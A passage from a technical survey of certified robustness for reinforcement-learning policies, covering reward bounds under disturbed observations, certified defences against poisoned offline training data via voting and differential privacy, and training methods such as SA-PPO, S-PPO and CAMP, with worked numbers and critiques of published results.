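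*How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (2026) uses a related approach to compute a lower bound on the optimal cost of controlling a random system, with applications to power grids. With reward defined as negative cost, this becomes an upper bound on the reward of any policy. A policy can therefore improve by at most the difference between this bound and its own certified reward.

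One can also certify the error of a neural value function. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) bounds this error for deterministic systems in continuous time, using how far the network is from satisfying the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) allows for a worst-case disturbance. If the network's error is at most ε₁ at the final time T and it violates the corresponding equation by at most ε₂ at earlier times, its value at time t is within ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) of the true value. However, this value indicates which states the system can reach, not the total reward it collects.

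## Guarantees against corrupted training data

The certificates described so far apply to a policy that has already been trained. An adversary who alters the training data changes the policy, which may then act badly even when its observations are accurate. The risk is greatest in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from recorded data, often collected by someone else.

The recordings consist of trajectories, each listing the transitions of one episode. A transition contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) certifies policies against two threats. In trajectory-level poisoning, the adversary interferes during data collection, so one altered step can change the rest of the episode, and the budget r is measured in trajectories.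 In transition-level poisoning, the adversary edits finished recordings, and r is measured in single transitions. The adversary may change a record to anything, add records or delete them.

Poisoned data can be hard to spot. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes an attack that adds a small red patch to images recorded with one action, such as "gas", and leaves the recorded actions unchanged. Policies trained to copy those recordings were highly vulnerable. In offline reinforcement learning, *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that poisoning consecutive steps did more damage than poisoning scattered ones. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) studies attacks on learned models of the environment, where small errors can build up over a planning horizon.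 Such an attack could undermine a certificate like CAROL's.

### Voting among separately trained policies

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), from the group behind CROP, gave the first computable certificates for this setting. It divides the trajectories into separate parts, typically 50, and trains one policy on each. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a part based only on that trajectory's contents, so adding or deleting one affects a single policy. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

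At each state the policies vote, and the agent takes the most popular action. Suppose 30 policies choose action A, 15 choose B and 5 choose C. Each corrupted policy can move one vote from A to B, which narrows the lead by two. The lead is 15, so corrupting up to seven policies cannot change the action.

For larger budgets, COPA computes which actions could win the vote. With K changes, an adversary can move at most K votes to an action, and must take them from the actions ahead of it. In the example, B can win once K reaches 8, and C once K reaches 13. A tree search like CROP-LORE's then follows each of these actions to find the lowest total reward.

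Voting requires discrete actions. If 50 policies each output a torque, they will probably output 50 slightly different numbers, so no action will have more than one vote. Unlike the vote at a single state, the tree search also needs a deterministic environment and a fixed starting state, for the same reasons as CROP-LORE's tree search.

One variant of COPA adds up the votes from several recent steps. This gave stronger certificates on Freeway, where the best action often stays the same for a while, but it often did worse than ordinary voting on the video game Breakout and a highway driving task. The search still took a lot of computation, and according to Liu and colleagues, it could cover only 400 of the usual 2,000 steps on Freeway and 75 of 600 on Breakout.

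### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Liu and colleagues add noise during training instead of dividing the data into separate parts. Their method relies on differential privacy, a property originally meant to limit how much a model reveals about any one person's data. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) had already used differential privacy to certify classifiers against poisoning.

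At each training step, the program draws a random batch of records and computes how each would change the network's weights. It shortens any change longer than a limit C, sums the changes, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC. A poisoned record can therefore shift an update only slightly, and the noise masks the shift, as in policy smoothing. To protect whole trajectories, the program limits the combined change from each trajectory.

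Because of the noise, the same dataset can produce many different policies. Let M(D) be the random policy that training on the dataset D produces. Training is (ε, δ)-private for r changes if, for every set S of policies and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most r records,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε and δ are small numbers that measure how much the poisoning affects training, not the size of a disturbance. For a given procedure, ε grows with r and the number of training steps, and shrinks as the noise increases.

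### From privacy to total reward

Suppose every total reward lies between 0 and b. Let J be the mean reward after clean training and J′ the mean after poisoned training. The reward bound follows in four steps:

1. The mean J is the integral, from 0 to b, of the probability that the learned policy earns more than t.
2. The policies that earn more than t form a set S, so the definition of privacy applies to each of these probabilities.
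3. Integrating both sides gives J ≤ e^ε J′ + bδ.
4. Rearranging gives J′ ≥ e^(−ε) (J − bδ).

For J = 90, b = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the certified reward is 0.607 × 89.9 = 54.5. The bound does not use the policy's actions or the environment's equations, so it holds for continuous torques and random environments. It applies to the mean reward over all policies that training could produce, so a single policy can do worse.

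The same privacy guarantee can give a much higher bound when applied to the mean shortfall, b − J, which poisoning can raise to at most e^ε(b − J) + bδ. In the example, the shortfall rises from 10 to at most 16.6, which certifies a reward of 83.4 instead of 54.5. With the other numbers unchanged, the shortfall gives the higher bound when ε is below about 2.2. The limit on the shortfall follows from the upper half of a lemma that Liu and colleagues prove, but their theorem uses only the lower half.

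Liu and colleagues also use Rényi differential privacy, which limits the Rényi divergence between the two distributions of policies. For an order α above 1, their bound is equivalent to

J′ ≥ b e^(−ε) (J/b)^(α/(α − 1)).

With α = 10 and ε = 0.5, this gives 54.0. The Rényi version bounds the privacy lost over thousands of training steps more tightly, so the same amount of noise usually gives a stronger guarantee.

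*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) tightens the account further. It keeps the smallest valid δ for every ε, a curve called the privacy profile, instead of a single pair. The paper certifies image classifiers, but one can apply the same calculation to reward. Suppose the poisoning can shift the outcome of training by half a standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and again J = 90 and b = 100:

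| Privacy account | Bound as published for rewards | Bound through the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, with δ = 0.001 and ε = 1.35 | 23 | 61 |
| Rényi, with the best α | 63 | 74 |
| Full privacy profile | 78 | 78 |

The full profile gives a lower bound of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − 0.5), which lies on the same curve as in policy smoothing. No bound that uses only the mean reward, its range and the size of the shift can be higher.

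When total rewards can be negative, Liu and colleagues bound the positive and negative parts separately. If total rewards range from −100 to 100 but training on clean data never produces a negative one, the certified reward in the first example falls only from 54.5 to 54.4.

### Certifying the action

For discrete actions, let p₁ be the share of learned policies that prefer the most popular action in a given state, and p₂ the share that prefer the runner-up. Poisoning cannot change the most popular action if

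e^(−ε) (p₁ − δ) > e^ε p₂ + δ.

A Rényi version uses the corresponding limits on the two shares. In practice, a program must estimate the shares from the policies it has trained. If all 50 policies agree and there are three actions, p₁ is at least 0.85 and p₂ at most 0.15 at 99.9 per cent confidence, so even this unanimous vote can be certified only while ε is below about 0.87. The certificate applies to the most popular action among all policies that training could produce, so a vote among 50 policies trained on poisoned data could still pick a different action if the margin is narrow.

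Liu and colleagues tested this on Freeway and Breakout. The table shows the number of trajectories that an adversary could change without changing the action, for policies trained with the Q-learning algorithm DQN. The noise level is σ, and the privacy account is Rényi:

| Game and method | Clean reward | Mean over states | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Freeway, noise 2.0 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
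| Freeway, noise 3.0 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 136 |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Breakout, noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |
| Breakout, noise 2.0 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 117 |

At a similar clean reward, noisy training tolerated about five times as many changes as COPA on Freeway, but hardly more in a typical state of Breakout. With 50 policies, COPA can never tolerate more than 25 changes, because 25 are enough to tie a unanimous vote. Replacing the Rényi account with a single pair of ε and δ reduced the Freeway mean at noise 2.0 from 58.7 to 0.7.

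### Reward certificates on Freeway, Breakout and HalfCheetah

For each task, Liu and colleagues used 2 million recorded transitions, from 976 trajectories on Freeway, 3,648 on Breakout and 2,000 on the simulated robot HalfCheetah. They trained 50 policies at each noise level and ran each ten times, which gave 500 estimates of total reward.

HalfCheetah is the only one of the three with continuous actions. Its mean reward was 96.5 without noise and 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at noise levels of 1, 2 and 3. At noise level 2, Liu and colleagues compared the certified reward with the reward after two simple attacks, which replaced the rewards in some trajectories with random numbers or reversed their sign:

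| Trajectories poisoned | Certified reward | Random rewards | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 400 (20%) | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

The certified reward is 44 per cent below the clean reward of 87.0 when 10 per cent of trajectories are poisoned, and 73 per cent below it when 20 per cent are. The attacks lowered the reward much less, but they changed only the rewards in the training data, whereas the certificate also allows for false states and actions.

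For the same certified reward, the adversary could change about ten times as many transitions as trajectories. But a HalfCheetah trajectory has about 1,000 transitions, so the trajectory certificate covers far more altered data. It also covers changes to individual transitions, since r altered transitions belong to at most r trajectories.

On Freeway, an adversary could poison 7.17 per cent of trajectories before the certified loss reached half, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. On Breakout, the figures were 2.05 and 0.0075 per cent. These comparisons exaggerate the difference between the methods. With 976 trajectories, 0.008 per cent is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so COPA's figure must refer to a larger dataset. COPA tolerates a fixed number of changes regardless of dataset size, so the percentage it tolerates falls as the dataset grows. COPA's reward certificates also covered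 shorter episodes, and specific runs rather than the mean.

### How secure the reward figures are

The first difficulty with the reward certificates is sampling error. The 500 runs are not independent, because each group of ten shares a policy. If they were independent, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin at 99.9 per cent confidence would be 0.087, or 8.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The published formula adds this margin to the estimate instead of subtracting it, which is probably a misprint. If we average each policy's ten runs and treat the 50 policies as the sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 26 points. This lowers the clean reward of 87.0 to about 61 before allowing for any poisoning.

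Yang and colleagues' agents collected thousands of points on HalfCheetah, so scores near 90 are probably normalised, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert. The range in the theorem must extend beyond 0 and 100, because a robot that runs backwards can score below 0 and one that outperforms the expert can score above 100.

The privacy accounting may also be flawed. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* points out that the analysis in *Enhancing the Antidote* ignores that, with larger poisoning budgets, several poisoned records can land in the same batch and shift the update further. This hardly matters for a few edits among 2 million transitions, but it could matter a great deal for trajectories. Liu and colleagues report a batch size of 32. If that means 32 of HalfCheetah's 2,000 trajectories, 200 poisoned trajectories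 would put about three in each batch. At noise level 2, a single training step could then lower a success rate of 87 per cent to 37 per cent in the worst case. That is below the published certificate of 48.8 on a scale of 100, so either the batches contained fewer trajectories or the certificate is too high.

### What an action certificate for torques would need

Liu and colleagues define action certificates only for discrete actions, and for HalfCheetah they certify only the reward. An action certificate for continuous actions would have to show that the torque stays within chosen limits after poisoning.

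One way is to replace the vote with a median. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, do this for models that predict a number. With T models trained on separate data, T odd, suppose that m of them predict at most some limit. The median stays at or below this limit as long as the number of corrupted models is at most

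m − (T + 1)/2.

If 44 of 51 policies output a torque of at most 0.6, corrupting any 18 of the policies cannot push the median above 0.6, because at least 26 of the others still output 0.6 or less. The same calculation gives a lower limit on the median. For a robot with several motors, taking the median for each motor separately may produce a combined action that none of the policies would choose.

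In their experiments on prediction tasks, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified up to half of the predictions with 1 per cent of the data corrupted, and up to 30 per cent with 4 per cent corrupted. They also improved on the assumption that one altered record can change a model completely. If some models can provably withstand several changes, the adversary must change more records to move the median.

Differential privacy can also bound the median torque. If a share q of cleanly trained policies output a torque at or below y, the share after poisoning is at most e^ε q + δ. The median stays above y if that bound is less than one half. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the median after poisoning lies between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the clean torques. Estimating these percentiles from 50 policies at 95 per cent confidence widens the range to the 11th and 89th percentiles of the sample. Acting on the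 median of a finite number of poisoned policies would require a further margin.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a single network without voting or added noise. For each weight, it computes an interval containing the values that poisoned training could produce. At each training step, it bounds each record's contribution to the update, allows for the worst permitted changes to the data, and widens the intervals. Passing an observation through the network with these weight intervals gives a range of possible outputs.

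Sosnin and colleagues applied this to a network that predicts a car's steering angle from camera images. They trained it on five videos, then adjusted its last layers on a sixth with difficult lighting, where an adversary could slightly alter up to 300 of the recorded angles. They obtained a certified range for each predicted angle. The ranges widened as the number of altered angles grew, and were especially sensitive to the size of the alterations.

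The intervals are often loose because the program calculates each weight's interval separately, using the worst poisoned records for that weight. Useful results usually required large batches or short training. In a small test with ten weights, the intervals had a total width of 339.7. Exact optimisation reduced this to 15.3 but took 54 minutes instead of two seconds. On handwritten digits, voting among 3,000 models gave stronger certificates in every case but took about 20 hours.

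### Poisoned data and disturbed observations together

An adversary may poison the training data so that the policy fails only when a particular trigger appears during deployment. Separate certificates for training and deployment do not cover this combination. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* gives a formula for models trained on separate parts of the data, and the formula also works for continuous control.

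Suppose an agent has N policies, each trained on a separate part of the training data, and picks one at random for each episode. Adding or deleting R trajectories can corrupt at most R policies, so if total rewards lie between 0 and b, the mean total reward falls by at most bR/N. For example, with 50 policies, a maximum reward of 100 and a mean of 90 on clean data, adding or deleting five trajectories leaves a mean of at least 80. This certificate does not require discrete actions or a deterministic environment, but each of the 50 policies learns from only a fiftieth of the data.

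Adding noise to the observations extends it to both attacks. If the policies succeed in a share p of episodes without an attack, their success rate under poisoning and an episode budget of B is at least

(1 − R/N) × Φ(Φ⁻¹((p − R/N)/(1 − R/N)) − B/σ),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the observation noise. For p = 0.95, R/N = 0.1 and B = σ, the certified success rate is 65 per cent, compared with 74 per cent against disturbed observations alone.

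## Training policies to earn stronger certificates

Certificates for ordinary policies are often weak. One reason is that noise lowers clean reward, and no certificate can exceed the clean reward of the smoothed policy it covers. When Sun and colleagues smoothed a Pong agent that had a perfect score of 21, using noise of σ = 0.1 on the screen, its score fell to −20.8, almost the lowest possible. On Freeway, the same smoothing lowered the score from 34 to 22.2.

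The other reason is that a small change in the observation can cause a large change in the action. This widens every bound on the action, and therefore every reward bound computed from those bounds. Training can reduce both problems.

### Penalising changes in the action

SA-PPO and SA-DDPG, the robust training methods of Zhang and colleagues, add a penalty to the usual objectives of PPO and DDPG. For a single motor, with μ(s) the mean of PPO's Gaussian action distribution and σ its standard deviation, the penalty is

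½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of ((μ(ŝ) − μ(s))/σ)²,

where the sum runs over the states in the recorded runs. With several motors, the squares add up inside the maximum.

Each term is the largest KL divergence between the action distributions at s and at a permitted observation ŝ. The total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so a small penalty also keeps the distance D in Theorem 5 small. For example, if a disturbance moves the mean by 0.1σ, the KL divergence is 0.005, so D is at most 0.05 (the exact value is 0.04).

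DDPG's policy is deterministic, so SA-DDPG penalises the distance between the actions themselves:

(√(2/π)/σ) Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise one would add to the actions when running the policy. During training, σ only rescales the penalty.

The maximum over ŝ is hard to compute. Ordinary gradient ascent cannot move from ŝ = s, because the squared change is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues offer two solutions. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to each gradient step and searches for a bad observation, but may miss the worst one. The second method computes linear bounds on the network's output and penalises the largest change they allow. The true maximum cannot exceed this value, so reducing it tightens the limit on the true maximum.

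In the earlier two-input network, with input errors of up to 0.1 and action noise of σ = 0.1, linear bounds limit the change in its output to 0.2, which gives a penalty of 2. Interval bounds limit the change only to 0.4, which gives a penalty of 8, so training with them would penalize the policy for changes that cannot happen.

The table shows the mean clean reward, then the mean reward under the strongest of five attacks:

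| Robot and error per quantity | PPO | SA-PPO with SGLD | SA-PPO with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 → 734 | 3,523 → 1,403 | 3,704 → 1,224 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 → 914 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 4,487 → 2,076 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 → 884 | 6,624 → 6,074 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

Simply training on attacked observations was no substitute. PPO agents that trained under attack half of the time scored −11 on Walker2d even without an attack.

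Training with SGLD gave higher reward under attack than linear bounds did on all three robots and on three of the five SA-DDPG tasks. The clearest exception was an inverted pendulum, where linear bounds gave the full 1,000 points and SGLD gave 423. But reward under attack is a poor guide to which policy is easier to certify, because the two Pong agents had perfect scores and opposite certification results.

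### One family of bounds for three penalties

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) derives bounds on the lost reward from the penalties of SA-PPO, Radial and WocaR. For SA-PPO, its bound is Theorem 5 with the corrected constant and the average over visited states, both described earlier.

The bound for Radial is more informative. Let the advantage A(s, a) be the extra total reward from taking action a in state s instead of following the policy. Then

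lost reward ≤ L/(1 − γ) + 2γ max|A|/(1 − γ)² × average D,

where L is the average one-step loss, or −A(s, a), when the adversary picks the observations but the states are those of an undisturbed run. Radial's penalty reduces L, and SA-PPO's reduces D.

This bound can be much tighter than Theorem 5 when a single mistake has little effect on the total reward. If γ = 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, the average distance is 0.01, and no action changes the total reward by more than 0.1, the bound is about 20, compared with 200 from the corrected Theorem 5. When max|A| is above about 1, the second term alone is larger than the entire corrected Theorem 5 bound. Both bounds are still useless for deterministic policies with continuous actions.

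The bound for WocaR adds nothing. Its first term is the negative of an average advantage, measured relative to the attacked policy. By the identity that repaired CARRL's argument, this average is the lost reward itself, apart from the factor 1/(1 − γ). The bound therefore reads

lost reward ≤ −lost reward + 2 × (the SA-PPO bound),

which is just the SA-PPO bound rearranged. A better argument for combining the two penalties comes from another of the paper's theorems, which bounds how much the worst-case reward can fall from one training update to the next. WocaR's term raises that lower limit directly, while a large D weakens it.

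Andam and colleagues also learn the weight λ of the penalty, which earlier methods fix in advance. They set a tolerance Δ, such as 20 per cent of the clean reward, and after each round of training update

λ ← max(0, λ + ν(C − Δ)),

where C is the bound on lost reward and ν a step size. CAROL adjusts its multiplier in a similar way. The tolerance is not a guarantee, because the program estimates max|R| and max|A| from recorded runs and leaves out the terms for the change between successive policies. It is also very strict. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and a clean reward of 50, a 20 per cent tolerance requires an average D of 0.0005.

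To test the results, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers for each method on each robot. The table gives the clean reward and the lowest reward across three types of attack. All figures are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results:

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty, fixed weight | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
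| SA penalty, learned weight | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| Radial and SA, fixed weight | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| Radial and SA, learned weight | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| WocaR | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR and SA, fixed weight | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |

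None of the figures in this paragraph is a certificate. Adding the SA penalty helped Radial and WocaR on every robot, and the learned weight helped in four of the six comparisons. The fall from 6,129 to 401 on Walker2d is striking because SA-PPO agents in 2020 had kept more than 2,000 points at the same budget. Those were different agents, so stronger attacks may explain only part of the difference.

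### Training with the smoothing noise

S-PPO uses median smoothing during training as well as afterwards. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every motor, and the smoothed policy π̃ is a Gaussian distribution with the medians of both across the noisy copies. PPO then maximises its usual objective with π̃ in place of the network's own policy:

average of min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)Â), with ρ = π̃_new(a | s)/π̃_old(a | s).

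Here Â estimates the advantage of the recorded action, and ρ is the factor by which the update changes that action's probability. Clipping removes the incentive to move ρ more than c away from 1 in a single round. After training, the robot acts on the median of the means, without action noise.

The table gives rewards for some of the agents whose action ranges Sun and colleagues measured. The attacks shift every observed quantity by up to 0.075. The certified rewards assume a much smaller error, with an l2 norm of e at each of 1,000 steps. The smoothing noise has σ = 0.2.

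| Robot and training | Clean reward | Lowest under four attacks | Certified, e = 0.002 | Certified, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, PPO, noise added later | 3,582 | 401 | 1,263 | 657 |
| Walker, S-PPO | 4,552 | 944 | 4,585 | 2,189 |
| Walker, SGLD, noise added later | 4,290 | 717 | 4,159 | 1,839 |
| Walker, S-PPO with SGLD | 4,566 | 4,026 | 4,496 | 4,420 |
| Hopper, PPO, noise added later | 3,211 | 707 | 1,300 | 895 |
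| Hopper, S-PPO | 3,583 | 995 | 1,959 | 1,206 |
| Hopper, SGLD, noise added later | 2,354 | 1,059 | 1,773 | 1,212 |
| Hopper, S-PPO with SGLD | 2,894 | 1,523 | 2,783 | 2,661 |

Combining S-PPO with SGLD gives the best certificate at e = 0.01 on both robots. Training with noise did not help every method. It lowered WocaR's clean reward on Hopper from 3,535 to 2,335 and its certified reward at e = 0.01 from 1,473 to 1,360.

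Each certified figure is a percentile of the rewards from 1,000 noisy runs without an attack, calculated with the same formula as CROP-GRE's percentile bound. If the target is the median, as it is for S-PPO's actions, the certificate for e = 0.002 is the 34th percentile of those runs, and the one for e = 0.01 is roughly the 5th. On Walker, about 95 per cent of runs with S-PPO and SGLD therefore earned more than 4,420. Plain S-PPO did well in most runs, but about one in twenty earned 2,189 or less, which is why its certificate drops so sharply at the largest budget.

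Training improves a smoothing certificate by making bad episodes rarer under noise. In the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, raising the success rate under noise from 95 to 99 per cent raises the certified rate from 74 to 91 per cent for B = σ, and from 36 to 63 per cent for B = 2σ, before subtracting any margin for sampling error. Risk-averse training also targets these bad episodes, through the reward objective.

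A certified median is easier to obtain than a certified mean. For the full game of Pong, where policy smoothing had failed to give a useful bound on the mean, Sun and colleagues certified a median score of 18 against a total disturbance of 2.5σ. Even if 10,000 noisy games all ended with a score of 18, the lower bound on the mean against the same disturbance, using a Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin, would be −6.

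### Maximising the certified radius

In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) try to increase the certified radius directly. For policy smoothing, this radius is the largest episode budget at which the certified reward stays above a chosen target. The usual way to find it is by repeated search, which gives no gradient for training.

They therefore start from a simpler formula. If total rewards lie between a and b, the mean with noise is J, and the target is ξ, then the mean stays above ξ for every episode budget up to

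σ × [Φ⁻¹((J − a)/(b − a)) − Φ⁻¹((ξ − a)/(b − a))].

For rewards between 0 and 200, a mean of 180 and a target of 100, this radius is 1.28σ. It still depends on whole episodes, so CAMP turns to single steps, where the radius of a smoothed Q-learning agent grows with the gap between its best and second-best Q-values. The surrogate loss penalises small gaps:

λ × max(0, η − [Q(s + Δ, a₁) − Q(s + Δ, a₂)]),

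where Δ is random noise and a₁ and a₂ are the two actions with the highest Q-values. With η = 3 and Q-values of 2.0 and 1.5, the loss is 2.5λ. In the experiments η is the range of Q-values in the current batch, so the loss almost always pushes for a wider gap.

Adding this loss to ordinary Q-learning made the network overestimate rewards. CAMP solves this with two networks, which Wang and colleagues call policy imitation. A reference network learns Q-values from noisy observations in the usual way. The primary network, which becomes the agent, learns to match the reference network's relative ratings of the actions while also widening the gap. The program converts each network's outputs into probabilities and penalises the difference with a cross-entropy loss. The primary network's outputs no longer have to predict reward accurately. The gap loss is meant to apply only where the reference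 network also ranks a₁ highest, because otherwise it could make the agent more certain of a mistake.

A wider gap at each step does not guarantee a larger radius for the episode. The certificates are still valid, because Wang and colleagues compute them after training, using the theorem of Kumar and colleagues and 10,000 games per agent. In Cartpole with five-frame observations and σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified reward for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, compared with an agent trained only with noise. It also gave clear gains on a highway driving task and smaller ones on Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist. Training with CAMP usually took about twice as long.

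The theorem depends only on the total rewards of noisy games, so the gain must come from agents that score better, or fail less often, with noise. There is little evidence that wider gaps between the two actions' Q-values cause this. Wang and colleagues report that the smallest gap across 10,000 Cartpole games rose from 0 to at most 0.0002. But if a network's Q-values change continuously, the gap is zero wherever the network switches from one action to the other, so this minimum depends largely on how close the recorded states come to a switch.

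CAMP works only with discrete actions because it relies on a gap between the best and second-best actions, and a continuous action such as a motor torque has no second-best value. Wang and colleagues plan to extend it to continuous actions. For S-PPO, the natural counterpart of the gap would be the distance between the outer percentiles of the noisy actions, which determines the certified range of the median. Sun and colleagues also list using certificates in training as future work.

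### Rewards under attack and certified rewards

The reward an agent earns under attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case reward, and a weak attack gives a bound that is far too high. Noise can weaken an attack without making the agent safe.

Sun and colleagues found this problem in earlier tests of smoothed Q-learning agents. A common attack, projected gradient descent, computes which small change to the current observation would most discourage the chosen action. A smoothed agent never acts on that observation, only on noisy copies of it. Sun and colleagues therefore added a sample of the noise before computing each gradient. They tested both versions on S-DQN, their method for discrete actions, which removes noise from the image with a separate network before computing Q-values. With errors of up to 0.05 per pixel, the scores were:

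| Game | No attack | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

On Freeway, the agent would have seemed almost immune if judged by the ordinary attack. Adapting PA-AD, an attack that uses a learned adversary, made a smaller difference.

For S-PPO, the adapted versions of four attacks on Walker and Hopper lowered the reward more than the originals in only two of eight cases, and by less than 80 points. This may be because torques change gradually with the observation, so the gradient at the original observation approximates the gradients at noisy copies fairly well. Two of the four attacks also train an adversary on the agent's losses, which lets them adjust to the smoothing without redesign.

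In continuous control, a policy's reward under attack still depends heavily on which attack is used. An S-PPO agent for Humanoid earned 6,956 without an attack and at least 4,620 under three of the four attacks, but 265 under the fourth, PA-AD.

A certificate and an attack bound the worst case from both sides only if they concern the same policy, the same budget and the same feature of the reward. The S-PPO figures do not meet this condition. An error of 0.075 in each of Walker's 17 observed quantities has an l2 size of 0.31, which is 31 times the largest certified e. Over 1,000 steps, the l2 size grows to 49σ, and no percentile of the recorded runs is low enough to give a certificate. A certificate based on the 5th percentile would require noise of σ ≈ 6 on observations that the program has already normalised.

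At the smaller budget, the certificate is informative even without attack results. An attacker can always do nothing, so the worst-case median cannot exceed the clean median. For S-PPO with SGLD on Walker at e = 0.01, the worst-case median therefore lies between 4,420 and the clean median, which is probably close to 4,500. For plain S-PPO, the lower bound is only 2,189, and it would take a strong attack at that budget to tell whether the policy is vulnerable or the bound is loose.

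Wang and colleagues attacked their agents within l2 budgets for the whole episode, and the agents earned more reward than the certificates guaranteed. They explain that the certificate covers the worst case, and that their attacks use the budget from the first step onwards instead of saving it for the steps where it would do the most harm. The gap between earned and certified reward therefore reflects the weakness of the attack as well as any looseness in the bound.

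### Certifying one policy and deploying another

A smoothing certificate doesn't apply to the network without its noise. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) gives an example in which four robots share one policy and have to reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid. Each robot sees a small window around itself and either waits or moves in one of four directions. One of the training methods adds a penalty wherever the smoothed policy's certified radius is below 0.2.

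| Training method | Clean success | Success in the worst attack setting | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adversarial training | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| With radius penalty, same training loop | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| With radius penalty, separate copying stage | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The success rates are for the unsmoothed policy, the version Ahmed recommends deploying, while the radii are for the smoothed policy. Smoothing any of these policies with σ = 0.1 lowered clean success to about 65 per cent, so the certified version is too unreliable to use. Ahmed acknowledges this and treats the radius only as a sign of how smoothly the policy responds.

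The radius can be misleading even as a sign, since the policy with the largest radius was the least successful. That policy had learned by copying a trained teacher, and it then reached situations that were missing from the teacher's examples. The radii would also be too small to cover the attacks. Errors of up to 0.2 in each of the 75 inputs can have a combined l2 size of up to 1.7, about 12 times the radius of the best policy.

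Certificates based on linear bounds, such as those for SA-PPO, avoid the mismatch because they apply to the network that runs. S-PPO has a milder mismatch. Its reward certificate covers a policy that acts on one noisy observation per step, but in the main tests the robot acted on the median of 100. An adversary's shift appears in all 100 copies, so applying the theorem to the median policy would multiply the size of the disturbance by √100, or 10, and divide every certified budget by the same factor.

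The version with a single noisy observation is simpler to deploy. With one observation, plain S-PPO earned a reward of 4,654 on Walker, compared with 4,552 with 100 copies, and each step took a fifth as long.
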